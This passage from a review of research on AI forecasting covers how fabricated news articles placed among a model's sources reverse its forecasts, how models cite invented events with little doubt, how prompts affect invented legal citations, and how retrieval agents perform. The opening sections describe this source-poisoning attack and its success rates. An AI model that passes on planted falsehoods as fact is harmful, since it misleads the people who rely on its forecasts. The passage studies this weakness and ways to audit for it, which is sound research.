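Larger and newer models also rely on false sources. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, placed a fabricated news article among the articles that five models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, used for their forecasts. When the fabricated article contradicted a model's original forecast, the forecast reversed 82% of the time on stock questions and 74% of the time on prediction-market questions, which were tested on four of the models. Repeating the stock forecasts with no new article reversed 17% of them, so some would have changed anyway. A genuine article in the same position changed the forecast about a third as often as a fabricated one.

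Readers of the explanations would have had little warning that the event was invented. A language model reviewed the explanations from the simplest forecasting system and found that 95% cited the event as the reason for the forecast, while only 6% included any doubt that it had happened. The explanations probably gave the real reasons for the forecasts, as the 8B model's did.

Asking a model to check each article separately doesn't solve the problem. Models flagged 98% of the fabricated articles as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine ones. If 1 in 100 articles is fabricated, the chance that a flagged article really is one would be

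$$\frac{0.01\times0.98}{0.01\times0.98+0.99\times0.46}\approx 2\%.$$

A model can't tell from its own knowledge whether an event after its training is real or invented. It did much better when it could compare five articles and was told that exactly one was fabricated, picking the right one 94% of the time. An auditor doesn't know how many articles are fabricated, but can still look for independent reports of the same event. In a reconstruction of the AIA Forecaster, the component that reviews the individual forecasts noted weak sourcing in 29% of runs with a fabricated article. These notes seldom affected the result, because the system let the component replace the average forecast only when its confidence was high.

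*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) also found that one fabricated article moved 56% of forecasts across the 50% line. The publisher named in the article made no difference, so the models apparently gave little weight to where a report came from.

Invented base rates may still be persuasive. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that impossible statistics influenced models about 74% as much as valid ones. When asked to review a claim on its own, the models criticised it whether or not its statistics were valid. They questioned impossible statistics much less often when the claim was part of a larger task.

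### Nobody seems to have tested the prompts on this

The claim that solved examples or step-by-step prompts reduce hallucination hasn't been tested on forecasts. *User Says*, the essay by a developer of forecasting bots, recommends solved examples for this purpose but includes no experiment. It suggests that modern models already have much of the benefit of step-by-step prompts built in. To show why hallucination matters, the developer describes a bot that misreported one number from the internet and made a prediction so bad that it wiped out the gains from 16 modestly correct ones. A follow-up, *Better AI Fact Finding Through Model Choice*, gave 11 models factual questions that would help with a forecast and had other models compare their answers. All 11 got the same prompt, so the test doesn't show whether either technique reduces hallucination.

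Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) come closest to an audit in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*. They asked four leading models about 1,300 prediction-market events from 2023 and 2024. If a model remembered an event, it had to give the outcome and at least two supporting facts. A wrong outcome scored 0. A right outcome scored 1 if the explanation had no factual errors and 0.5 if it had any. For example, one model correctly recalled that Anna Sawai won an Emmy but gave the date as 22 September instead of 15 September.

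The average score was about 0.91 on events that the models claimed to remember. Both wrong outcomes and false details lowered the score. If false details caused all of the lost points, about 19% of the answers had the right outcome but a detected error, so the share can be at most that high. The true share of errors could be higher, because the checking model was told to flag a claim only when highly confident that it was wrong.

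Bhaskara and colleagues then looked at the ten past events most similar to each question. The model's Brier score on a question was about 0.020 worse for each event where it recalled the wrong outcome, compared with recalling the right outcome with some errors. The score was only 0.007 worse for each event it didn't recall at all. This suggests that a false memory harms forecasts more than a gap in memory. But judging by the sample sizes, the main analysis used the same events from 2023 and 2024, whose outcomes the models may have known. On questions that were still open, better recall of similar events went with forecasts slightly closer to the market price. In both cases, a third factor, such as good news coverage of a subject, could explain the link.

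A legal study gives some idea of what a direct test might find. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked every law and precedent that three models cited in their answers. These are the shares that were invented:

| Model | No examples | Solved examples | Examples and the text of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.7% (236 of 681) | 30.8% (177 of 574) | 22.8% (126 of 552) |
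| GPT-4o | 11.7% (12 of 103) | 11.5% (16 of 139) | 10.2% (17 of 166) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14.6% (21 of 144) | 17.6% (53 of 301) | 5.1% (18 of 356) |

Examples alone made little difference. The 4-point drop for o3 and the 3-point rise for Claude could easily be chance. But Claude cited about twice as many laws when it had examples, so the number it invented rose from 21 to 53. Adding the text of the law helped o3 and Claude much more. Forecasting differs because nobody can supply the decisive facts about an event that hasn't happened.

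Claude's result shows why a test on forecasts would have to count claims carefully. A prompt that asks only for a probability produces no explanation and therefore no false claims, so any prompt that asks for reasoning would look worse by comparison. A fair control prompt would ask for a short explanation after the number. Researchers would report the number of false claims per forecast and the share of all claims that were false. They would check each claim against what was known on the day of the forecast, without knowing which prompt had produced it. They would need about 900 claims per prompt to reliably detect a fall in the false share from 20% to 15%, and more in practice because claims in the same explanation tend to be right or wrong together.

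### Retrieval as an alternative

A model can get the missing information by searching for it. *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* (Hsieh, Fu and Chen, 2024) describes an early agent that used ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between writing down its thoughts and taking actions such as a web search. On 201 questions from April 2024, the median of three forecasts had a Brier score of 0.169, compared with 0.210 for GPT-4o without search and 0.172 for the human crowd.

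The search probably mattered more than the alternating thoughts. A single forecast by the agent scored 0.180, while the earlier system by Halawi and colleagues, which also used news, scored 0.177. Some of the gain could also come from leaked answers, because Hsieh and colleagues relied on the kind of date limit that El Lahib and colleagues later found unreliable. Hsieh and colleagues argue that chain-of-thought without outside information can lead to hallucination, but they didn't count false claims.

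Zhang, Abbood and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Simplicity in LLM-Based Event Forecasting*, compared ReAct with a single retrieval step. They used MIRAI, a benchmark where the model predicts what kinds of events will take place between two countries, such as a public statement or a threat. The score is F1, which combines the share of predicted events that were right with the share of actual events that the model predicted. These are the results for 100 forecasts one day ahead:

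| Model | ReAct | Frequencies of past events | List of past events | News titles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.5 | 40.0 | 41.2 | 14.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.1 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 13.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.6 | 24.9 | 31.5 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 41.8 | 44.1 | 46.7 | 14.5 |

Giving the models past records worked better than letting them search and reason in several steps, and for GPT-4o-mini it used about a tenth as many tokens. News titles scored poorly, but the model had to answer with numerical codes for each kind of event, and titles don't contain those codes, so the scores don't prove that news is useless.

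Zhang and colleagues also gave the models the information gathered with ReAct, with and without the thoughts written during the search. Including the thoughts generally lowered the smaller models' scores. They scored higher with thoughts written by Llama 3 70B than with their own, so the quality of the reasoning seems to matter as well as the amount.

A newer comparison, *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026), has similar results. It tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, hid all articles dated after the simulated day of the forecast, and excluded questions whose answers a model might have seen in training.

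| What the model could do | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 58.7% |
| Build a network of causes and effects from memory | 56.6% |
| Search for articles | 68.8% |
| Search and build a network | 64.4% |

Search raised accuracy by about 10 points. Building a network of causes didn't help, with or without search. Chi and colleagues also found that about 63% of the sources the search agents cited were among the articles that a later review identified as relevant to the outcome. This figure measures whether the agents found relevant sources, not whether they described them correctly.

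Retrieved news can also make forecasts worse. Karkar and Chopra gave four models up to ten news snippets per question. Average accuracy rose from 47% to 59% on finance questions but fell from 63% to 49% on entertainment questions. Across all six subjects, it fell from 64% to 62%. Each subject had only 25 questions, so the differences between subjects may be partly due to chance.

The Brier scores are less reliable than the accuracy figures. GPT-4.1 supposedly got 88% of the geopolitical questions right with a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had matched its answers, each right answer would have scored at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the worst possible average would have been $0.88\times0.25+0.12\times1=0.34$. The scoring probably treated confidence in "no" as a probability of "yes", as seems to have happened in Nel's test.

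Models that can search the web still add claims of their own. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) checked general answers from chatbots with web search. At least 15% to 20% of the claims had no support in any page the search returned, and these claims were less accurate than the rest. An auditor with limited time could therefore have the model link every factual claim in a forecast to a passage, and check the claims without links first.
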